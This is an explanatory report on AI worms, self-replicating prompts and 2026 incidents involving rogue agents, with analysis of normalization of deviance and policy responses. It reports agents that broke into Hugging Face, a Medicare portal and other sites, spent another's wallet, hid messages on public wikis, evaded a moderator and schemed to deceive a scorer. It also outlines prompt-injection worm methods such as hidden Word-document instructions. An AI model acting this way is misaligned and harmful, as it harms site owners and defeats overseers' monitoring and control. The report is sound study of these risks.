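Nobody could switch off the Morris worm from one place, but many AI agents rely on a model that runs on a company's servers. If that company can recognize an infection, it can refuse to serve the affected agents or filter out the text that spreads it. This gives the company some of the control MySpace had over its profiles in 2005.

This control would also deprive victims of the use of their own infected agents. The text would stay in the agents' files and could start spreading again if the victims switched to another provider's model. Filtering is harder when agents reword the text, because the provider can't search for an exact match.

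A provider can also retrain its model, and everyone who uses the new version gets the benefit without installing anything. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure may overstate Sol's resistance, since OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks.

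### What open-weight models change

None of this works against an adaptive worm that carries its own model. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer can't refuse the worm's requests, limit their number or see what they contain. Someone who controls the computer can also bypass the model's safety training.

Open weights cause a milder problem for ordinary agents. If a developer releases a version of a model that resists self-replicating prompts, people who run the old version stay vulnerable until they replace it, like the administrators who never updated OpenSSL.

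Guan and colleagues also argue that the worm makes even computers with no valuable data worth infecting, because it runs on stolen machines and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The Morris worm ran on other people's machines too, but this worm also uses them to work out how to attack the next target, which used to take a skilled person.

### Who counts as the author

Robert Morris wrote his worm himself, and the experts who took it apart could learn something about his intentions from the code. The texts in *Mind Viruses* are harder to attribute to an author. The researchers chose the causes and the scoring system, but a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the texts for the programming tests over many rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. Agents then reworded some of these texts as they passed them on, so the person who starts one may not recognize it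 ten agents later. The researchers also think mind viruses could arise without anyone designing them.

It is easier to say who is responsible for an adaptive worm, because somebody has to build and release it. But that person may not know which machines it will attack or how. Investigators who captured a copy would find a goal and a model, not a fixed list of attacks. They could still look for destructive instructions, but finding none would be less reassuring than it was in 1988, because the model may generate actions that nobody wrote down.

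Someone who wants to release a harmless worm also has trouble predicting what it will do. Morris misjudged how a fixed program would behave, and a program that makes its own plans is harder to predict.

### GovAI's damage estimates

Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate the cost of worms that people build with AI's help. They considered only worms that damage data on a large scale, as WannaCry and NotPetya did, so their estimates don't cover self-replicating prompts. They also did not study worms that run on their own AI model.

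They think the hardest part of building such a worm is finding what they call an "elite exploit". It must work on widely used software, spread without anyone clicking on anything and give the attacker extensive control of the machine. They asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop one within three months of full-time work. In the default scenario, anyone could download the AI models, which had no safeguards.

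Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti's own risk model, which counts only the first major worm, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

All these figures assume that AI gives hackers this ability. If you think there is a 20% chance of that happening in a given year, the expected increase is 0.2 times $1 billion to $10 billion, or $200 million to $2 billion.

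Respondents also judged two ways of reducing the risk. One was to keep the models on the developer's servers, with safeguards, and the other was to give trusted defenders access four months before a public release. The median respondent thought both would help, but opinions varied widely on how much. Some doubted that four months would be long enough.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, so a few different respondents could have changed the medians a lot. Halstead and Righetti say the results are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits. The median expert had expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

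## Agent exploits on the open internet that did little damage

AI agents have already caused trouble outside the laboratory, but far less than the multibillion-dollar worms that Halstead and Righetti asked their experts to imagine. Early in 2026, most of it came from people attacking other people's agents. In the incidents that came to light later that year, OpenAI's own agents broke the rules, usually to finish tests the company had set them.

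### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents, attracted wide attention at the end of January 2026. It served OpenClaw agents, which checked the site every four hours to read posts and write their own. Every post was text from a stranger, so people who connected an agent to the site exposed it to prompt injection.

*I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes how a researcher at the security company Tenable joined Moltbook by posing as an agent. The researcher's first post got no replies and the second got three, all spam. One invited the researcher to join a church by running an installation command. The researcher then asked agents about their owners and their computers, and posted a command to see whether any would run it. Some agents gave away their owners' first names and hobbies, but the experiments had only "minimal success". The researcher thought a determined attacker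 could do better, and saw no sign of anyone taking over agents in bulk.

If nobody ran the researcher's command, that is only weak evidence that the agents were hard to fool, because many of the accounts may not have belonged to agents. Nolan reports that the security company Wiz found only 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, or about 88 accounts each. Moltbook had no way to tell an AI from a simple script, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said he could register a million agents in minutes.

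Wiz also discovered that Moltbook's developer, who had left all the programming to an AI, had not secured the main database. Anyone who found a key in the website's code could read and change almost everything in the database, including private messages, tens of thousands of email addresses and the credentials of about 1.5 million agents. An attacker could have inserted an instruction into a popular agent's posts, and it would have reached many other agents without having to spread from one to the next.

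It is unclear whether anyone did this. Tenable calls the database "compromised" and says that credentials leaked, but neither Tenable nor Nolan names a victim, so on that evidence it was a near miss.

Within days, another group of researchers found 14 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace that were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the user's computer. One reached the marketplace's front page and tricked people into pasting in a command that downloaded code for stealing data or cryptocurrency.

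### Self-replicating prompts in the wild

There is no confirmed case of a self-replicating prompt spreading in the wild. Moltbook was an obvious place for one to start. Tenable's researcher saw a comment there telling agents to update their instructions with a piece of text in order to be free. An agent that obeyed and then posted the same comment would have spread a self-replicating prompt, but the researcher didn't report any agent doing so.

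Such a prompt would also have spread fairly slowly. If the number of infected agents had doubled with each visit, every four hours, it would have taken 80 hours to reach a million, compared with about 20 for the Samy worm.

*A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes a more recent attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which Håkon Måløy carried out only as a demonstration. An attacker hides instructions in a Word document where a reader can't see them. When somebody asks Copilot to use that document as a source, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file, which can then infect others. The Concept virus spread between Word documents in 1995, and people still share documents in much the same way.

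OpenAI's attacking model had found self-replicating prompts during training, but the company said in September that it had seen no sign of them in real incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because a prompt without a payload could spread some way before anyone noticed.

### The messages on DseWiki

In May 2026, agents run by OpenAI began leaving messages for one another on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki about programming that anyone can edit. The researchers who later found the messages think OpenAI had given the agents difficult research questions and let them read web pages but not post anything. The agents found that some older websites accepted edits in ways this restriction did not cover.

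Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that the agents started posting links on DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed and deleted what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

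The agents were mostly looking for answers, because their tasks seem to have had a time limit and sharing saved work. But they also exchanged advice on cheating and hiding their actions. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), some posts discussed impersonating the wiki's moderators or attacking it through cross-site scripting, the kind of flaw the Samy worm exploited. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that agents also tried to tamper with the site. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called this a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed.

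Ars Technica counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, while Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits. The number of names only roughly indicates the number of agents, because the agents chose their own names and each could have used several.

It is less clear whether anything spread. The messages passed from agent to agent, but the agents went looking for them, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a message made its readers copy it elsewhere. Willison wondered how so many agents chose the same obscure wiki. One possibility he raised was that training rewarded the agents that used it, so later versions of the model started out knowing where to go. In that case the habit would have spread through training, and deleting the messages would not have removed it. OpenAI had not said whether this happened.

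The wiki's moderator saw the messages first but had no reason to connect them with OpenAI. After the attack on Hugging Face, four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd, decided to search the internet for other traces of agents. They asked a Chinese model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website agents might be able to write on, and in late August they connected the messages with OpenAI. About half the names on DseWiki suggested a link to the company. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards.

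The researchers published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had considered the incident "similar to the ones we'd shared". That might explain why OpenAI saw nothing new to tell other researchers, but the people who ran the wiki still needed to know. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said OpenAI had not been in touch.

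### Other websites

Other people began searching for more sites as soon as the report came out. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding one new site after another. Many volunteers matched text or user names from DseWiki with identical ones elsewhere, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

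Five days after the first report, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) compared the findings of six investigators and groups. Everyone interviewed agreed that the agents had used more than ten further sites, but one counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim, and described the behaviour as "in some ways closer to spam" than to hacking.

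Most of the traces the agents left were small. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) mentions about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up, and just over 100 messages on text-sharing sites. The agents also collected access keys that people had carelessly left in public, and used them to get public crime statistics from an FBI website. The researchers said the agents had not got into a private database. But the agents also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times and, in doing so, left somebody's key in a log that anyone could read.

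The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and published the results on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits by OpenAI agents, none of them on pages ordinary readers would see, and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) adds that some of the edits seemed designed to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites.

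The foundation also said that heavy traffic from the agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May. If so, the agents did more harm by requesting too many pages than by anything they wrote. The Christmas program of 1987 similarly did its damage by clogging networks.

### Government data and a cryptocurrency wallet

On 18 June, while other agents were filling DseWiki with messages, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information "at this stage".

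The agent had also gained write access to file servers, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). It could perhaps have altered or deleted official statistics. It probably left them alone because it only needed to look something up.

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in and slow to report it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) dates the discovery to mid-August, when the company was going through old records because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and about four weeks after discovering it, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at the agency responsible. The company later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The Australian government took another two weeks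 to tell the public.

At almost the same time, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published evidence of attacks on other targets, including two more Australian statistics agencies, the American site Data USA and the University of New Mexico's digital library. It found "strong evidence" of similar activity as early as March. The most recent activity was in mid-September, a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls, and included failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange.

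Transluce stressed that nobody had asked these agents to hack anything. The agents were looking up ordinary data, and tried to break in when they could not find it on the public pages. This matters because people had often explained earlier incidents as by-products of tests in which OpenAI told its agents to hack something.

In September OpenAI began publishing its own list of incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that disclosure is voluntary, so the company can still choose not to report an incident. By mid-October the list had grown to 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest additions, which all happened in June. OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September.

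In one incident, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. A separate model that OpenAI used to grade the work marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have rewarded the break-in. In another incident, an agent looking up public data got into internal systems and changed them. OpenAI classed both incidents as critical.

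In a third case, an agent found publicly available details of somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something it needed. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI's report describes it as a test wallet, so the owner may not have lost much.

More incidents will probably emerge. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) says the company was still working through about 50 petabytes of records and had found nothing worse than the attack on Hugging Face.

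### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of agents' ability to exploit software flaws. To pass, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July one of them started an improvised message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

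The route from an impossible task to an attack on another company went roughly as follows:

1. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the right flag for any task without exploiting anything.
2. They assumed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag that they had obtained in the wrong way.
3. They started projects to deceive the scorer, for example by tampering with their own records or by replacing the software they were supposed to attack.
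4. To learn more about how the scorer worked, they attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. About 700 agents took part.

Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade. If so, the agents could have submitted their forged flags on the first day and passed without attacking anybody.

Agents recruited one another into the attack without any text having to copy itself. They recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues checked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this one. Many of the later members joined because OpenAI started new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so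 the board did not grow like an epidemic. The attack wound down on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended.

The investigation was unusually well informed but had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removals. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

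They did not look into the harm to Hugging Face, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack on 19 July according to Willison, or 20 July according to Nolan, about a week after it ended. OpenAI had made the attack public by 21 July, moving much faster than it later did with Australia.

### Two tests that went outside their limits

OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further incidents on 4 August, both from tests that other organizations were running on its models.

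Irregular, a security testing company, had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But the name it had made up for the target belonged to a real website, and Irregular had connected the test to the internet by mistake. The model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used the credentials for operating it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. It had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

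The model was doing the job its instructions gave it. The testers did not mean to attack anyone, and apparently the model didn't either, but that did not leave the website's owner any better off.

In the other test, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools for attacking a simulated network. One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, put attack code on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that anyone outside the test connected to the server. The same model also used an access key that another company's agent had left in public.

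AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare break-in. AISI's job was easier because it was watching a single test, but its speed suggests live monitoring could have caught some of OpenAI's incidents much earlier.

AISI identified 19 events in which agents did more than they should have, and 17 of them involved models from another laboratory. Irregular also reported related incidents with other laboratories' models. Most of the known incidents involve OpenAI, but that is partly because volunteers were searching for its agents and the company has published a list.

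### Which incidents were harmless

The people affected did not fully consent to any of these incidents. The wikis gave partial consent by inviting anyone to edit them, but DseWiki's moderator had deleted the messages, which made it clear that they were not welcome. The table applies the other three tests: intent, payload (here, what the program or agent did) and outcome.

| Incident | Did a person intend harm? | What the program or agent did | Known harm | Harmless in outcome? |
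|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable's fake agent on Moltbook | No | Asked agents for information and posted a command | Agents revealed minor details about their owners | Yes |
| Moltbook's open database | No | Exposed credentials, email addresses and messages | No known victims | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Fake OpenClaw add-ons | Yes | Infected computers to steal data and cryptocurrency | Number of victims unknown | No |
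| DseWiki and similar sites | No | Posted messages and reused access keys | Hours of cleaning up | Yes |
| Wikimedia | No | Made unapproved edits and sent heavy traffic | Possibly part of an outage | Yes |
| Medicare statistics | No | Broke in and opened non-public files | No personal information known to be affected | Doubtful |
| Hospital bed data | No | Bypassed access controls and downloaded data | None reported | Doubtful |
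| Changes to internal systems | No | Got in and altered live systems | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Cryptocurrency payment | No | Spent somebody else's money | Probably a small loss | Probably |
| Hugging Face | No | Broke in | Access to five customer datasets | No |
| Irregular's test | No | Broke into a stranger's website and used its credentials | Affected the site's own data | No |
| AISI's test | No | Put attack code on the open internet | None found | Yes |

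In the doubtful cases, the amount of damage depends on what was in the files and systems, which only their owners can judge. The attack on Hugging Face was mild for one involving 700 agents, but the agents accessed its customers' data, which they had no right to do whatever they were looking for.

Good intentions are even less reassuring with these agents than they were with worms. OpenAI's staff appear to have meant no harm, but the agents chose their own methods, and several continued after questioning in their reasoning whether they had permission.

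An agent's actions also depend on its task and the obstacles it meets. Most of these agents were trying to get statistics or a passing score, and destroying things would have done little to help. An agent with the same access to Medicare's servers but a different task could have done far more damage.

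## Whether harmless agent exploits warn people or make the risk seem normal

About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but most of the company's customers lost nothing. People may conclude either that the next attack could be far worse or that such attacks are less dangerous than they had feared. There are serious arguments for expecting each reaction, and the months since July are the first real test of those arguments.

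### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite a known fault in its booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the O-rings, the rubber seals in each booster's joints, but after several earlier flights engineers found seals that the gas had eroded. Wright recounts in *Normalization of Deviance* (2025) that officials kept approving launches until Challenger was destroyed 73 seconds into its flight and all seven crew members died.

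Each time engineers found damage, they analyzed it, decided that the seals could withstand that much, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next review started from that decision, so damage that surprised people in 1981 was expected by 1985. For this reason, Vaughan did not think that the managers had simply broken the rules.

Her account of how people come to accept a risk has five steps:

1. People adopt a safety rule because they expect harm if they break it.
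2. Breaking the rule saves time or money.
3. Most breaches do no harm.
4. People take each harmless breach as evidence that breaking the rule is safe.
5. They compare the next breach with the last one, not with the original rule, so the breaches grow.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because a safe outcome is some evidence of safety, though it may be very weak evidence. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every flight had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance that the first 24 would all succeed was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If every flight had a 4% chance, it was still 38%. NASA could not tell from 24 safe flights whether the risk was 1% or 4%.

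Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red. His rule is that nobody should trust a language model's output, so there must be ordinary security checks between the model and anything it can affect. Companies break this rule when they let an agent act on its own output. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or stop asking a person to approve the agent's actions. Rehberger points out that companies now sell agents while warning customers that the agent might let an attacker into their computers. He blames competition and a series of "temporary" shortcuts that become permanent.

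The comparison with NASA is imperfect. NASA had a written design standard, and its engineers recorded each departure from it. Many AI companies never adopted Rehberger's rule, so they can't have drifted away from it. Some of their customers may also have reasonably decided that a useful agent is worth a small risk. Rehberger is more convincing when he describes how developers kept building agents with the same weakness after researchers had demonstrated one prompt injection after another. He attributes this to either ignorance or acceptance.

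Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection while it had caused no headline-grabbing economic harm. His candidate for a "Challenger disaster", the agents' social network Moltbook, did not cause one. The best-known agent incident of the year, at Hugging Face, didn't involve an outside attacker.

### What ten harmless incidents prove

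Suppose you think that the chance of serious harm in any one incident is either 1% or 10%, and you consider both equally likely. Ten incidents then pass without serious harm. If the chance is 1%, the probability of this happening is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the chance is 10%, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives your new confidence in the lower figure:

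0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.349) ≈ 0.72

It is now reasonable to be about 72% confident that the chance of an incident doing serious harm is 1%. Your estimate of that chance for the next incident falls from 5.5% to about 3.5%, which justifies relaxing a little.

Suppose instead that all ten were harmless only because their authors chose a mild payload, as Samy Kamkar did. They would have been harmless whether the chance of serious harm from an author who doesn't hold back was 1% or 10%. The probability of the evidence is therefore 1 in both cases, and the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so you have learned nothing about that chance and have no reason to feel safer.

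The incidents of 2026 fall somewhere between these cases. Nobody chose a mild payload for OpenAI's agents, but their tasks gave them little reason to destroy anything. We can learn something from their record about agents with similar tasks, but very little about an agent working for a thief. If only five of the ten incidents were informative, your confidence in the lower figure should rise to 62%, not 72%.

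The number of incidents matters too. If each incident has a 5.5% chance of being serious, ten incidents should produce 0.55 serious ones on average. If people use many more agents the next year and there are 100 incidents at 3.5% each, the average is 3.5. Each incident looks safer, but the expected number of serious ones has risen more than sixfold. The calculation also assumes that the chance of an incident being serious stays the same as agents become more capable, which is doubtful.

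### Near-miss experiments

People don't usually update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after a lucky escape. Dillon and Tinsley argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers count a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterwards. In one study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager who had the near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and gave the one who failed a different rating.

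In another experiment, participants saw data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and they attribute the riskier choices to a drop in the risk people felt. A near miss can therefore lead people to take more risk even when they know the failure rate.

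Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research on floods and hurricanes by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. Their examples of near misses include a house that escaped damage because of where the trees happened to stand. Professional risk experts and members of the public who had experienced a near miss both took fewer precautions against the next threat.

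But a near miss can also make people more careful. In a 2012 paper that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the same three researchers found that people underestimate later dangers if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. If they see it as a disaster that almost happened, they take more precautions. After a hurricane turns away from a town at the last moment, residents who think "it missed us" may stay at home next time, while those who think about what would have happened if it had hit may leave.

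Signs of damage make people more likely to see an event as alarming. In related experiments, people who escaped harm and saw no obvious signs of damage felt more optimistic and did less to protect themselves. A harmless exploit leaves few such signs, so this research suggests it will tend to reassure people unless someone explains how close it came to doing harm.

Much of this evidence comes from people imagining a hurricane or a space mission, and the effect does not appear in every experiment. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when people were uncertain what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued the insurance on their own. AI companies also have to guess what others will do, since a company that slows down is at a greater disadvantage if its rivals carry on. A company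 could therefore take a near miss seriously and still not act on it.

### Why a scare might lead to action

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters, which he called "focusing events", change the political agenda. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. It must do harm or show that greater harm is possible in future, so a nearly harmless event can qualify.

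Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event had more effect on policy when an organized group was ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers had proposals waiting when an earthquake struck, whereas hurricanes had fewer such advocates. Members of Congress had argued for years about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and they passed a law the following year.

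The argument that an exploit will act as a warning needs these premises:

1. The exploit shows that a weakness is real.
2. People with the power to act hear about it and agree on its cause.
3. Somebody has a remedy that they can afford.
4. They adopt it before their attention moves on.
5. The remedy stays in place and prevents later harm.

A harmless exploit can satisfy the first premise just as well as a harmful one can. It is less likely to satisfy the next three, because people who have lost nothing have less reason to listen, pay or hurry.

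The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a hopeful precedent. It was expensive because it ruined a reactor, but it released little radiation, and O'Reilly's *AI's 'SolarWinds Moment' Will Occur; It's Just a Matter of When* credits it with safety improvements across the nuclear industry. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI".

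### What it took to change OpenAI

OpenAI had several warnings between May and July 2026, each more damaging than the last. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough detail to compare the company's responses.

| When | What happened | Cost to OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None that anyone noticed | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
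| 4 July | Agents overloaded an internal service that supplied software | An outage | Blocked one route, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 9 to 19 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and other systems, including OpenAI's own | A public scandal and a long investigation | Halted much of its research, then paused some training and tightened its controls |

The response grew stronger as the harm increased. The harmless signs in May had little effect, and after the outage OpenAI repaired the service without understanding what the agents had been doing. Only the attack on another company, which did some harm, led to major changes.

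This looks like normalization, though it may have been partly confusion. Vaughan's engineers knew about the damaged seals and accepted them, whereas the OpenAI leaders who responded to the outage apparently did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) has better evidence of normalization. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Models had escaped from their test environments before, and staff had tried to patch each hole.

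OpenAI also had monitors that read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing power at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A company that leaves the monitors off saves money every day and, on most days, has no incident.

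On 26 August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In the 2012 near-miss paper's terms, it was describing a disaster that almost happened. Booth did the same by pointing out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI also said that the incident had not affected customer data or its products, which readers could find reassuring.

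The company's new rules are stricter than any of its measures in early July. It now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

These rules have not yet been shown to prevent harm, which is the last test of whether a warning worked. Transluce found that OpenAI's agents were still attempting break-ins a month after the company announced the new rules.

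### Which responses the incident caused

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. This response is the easiest to explain, because the company would have had no reason to make the change in July without the attack.

It is harder to say what caused the two-week pause in training. OpenAI gave two reasons for its new safeguards: the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. That policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, it described them as a response to the incident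 and, separately, to Astra's abilities.

Both accounts could be true if the incident made OpenAI speed up work that Astra would soon have required. In that case, the incident was a warning, but it had less effect than the headlines suggested. The pause was also only partial, since smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

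In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. The incident may have led OpenAI to hold the model to a stricter standard, since the company had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. But those results would be reason enough to cancel a release.

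American policy began to shift before the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini date the change to April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed security officials and financial regulators. In early June President Trump ordered a classified process for testing such models and invited companies to submit them 30 days before release. The attack came a month later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not prompt regulation by itself but added to several "wake-up moments".

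On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies promised four layers of control: controls on the models themselves, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee everything (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also promised to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

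Mascellino connects that promise to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The incidents probably influenced the accord's wording more than the decision to make one, since the administration was already moving towards closer oversight.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies accepted the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold a board review in January. The arrangement is voluntary. Trump called it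 morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Calls for a slowdown also became more prominent after July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "a good time to slow down", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. All the leading AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* called a slowdown letter "a major landmark" and credited campaign groups that had been working towards one. This fits Birkland's finding that events have more effect when somebody has a proposal ready.

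| Response | Evidence that the incident caused it | Other causes | Likely role of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing order, early June | None: it came first | Mythos | None |
| Emergency halt to some research, July | OpenAI acted immediately after the attack | None apparent | Main cause |
| Training pause and new monitoring, August | OpenAI named the incident as a reason | Astra's abilities and an existing commitment | Brought them forward |
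| Cancelled release, September | OpenAI had tightened its standards | The model's own test results | Small or indirect |
| White House accord, September | A promise about unintended access | The policy shift since April | Shaped the wording |
| Deadlines, December | They carry out the accord | The accord itself | Indirect |
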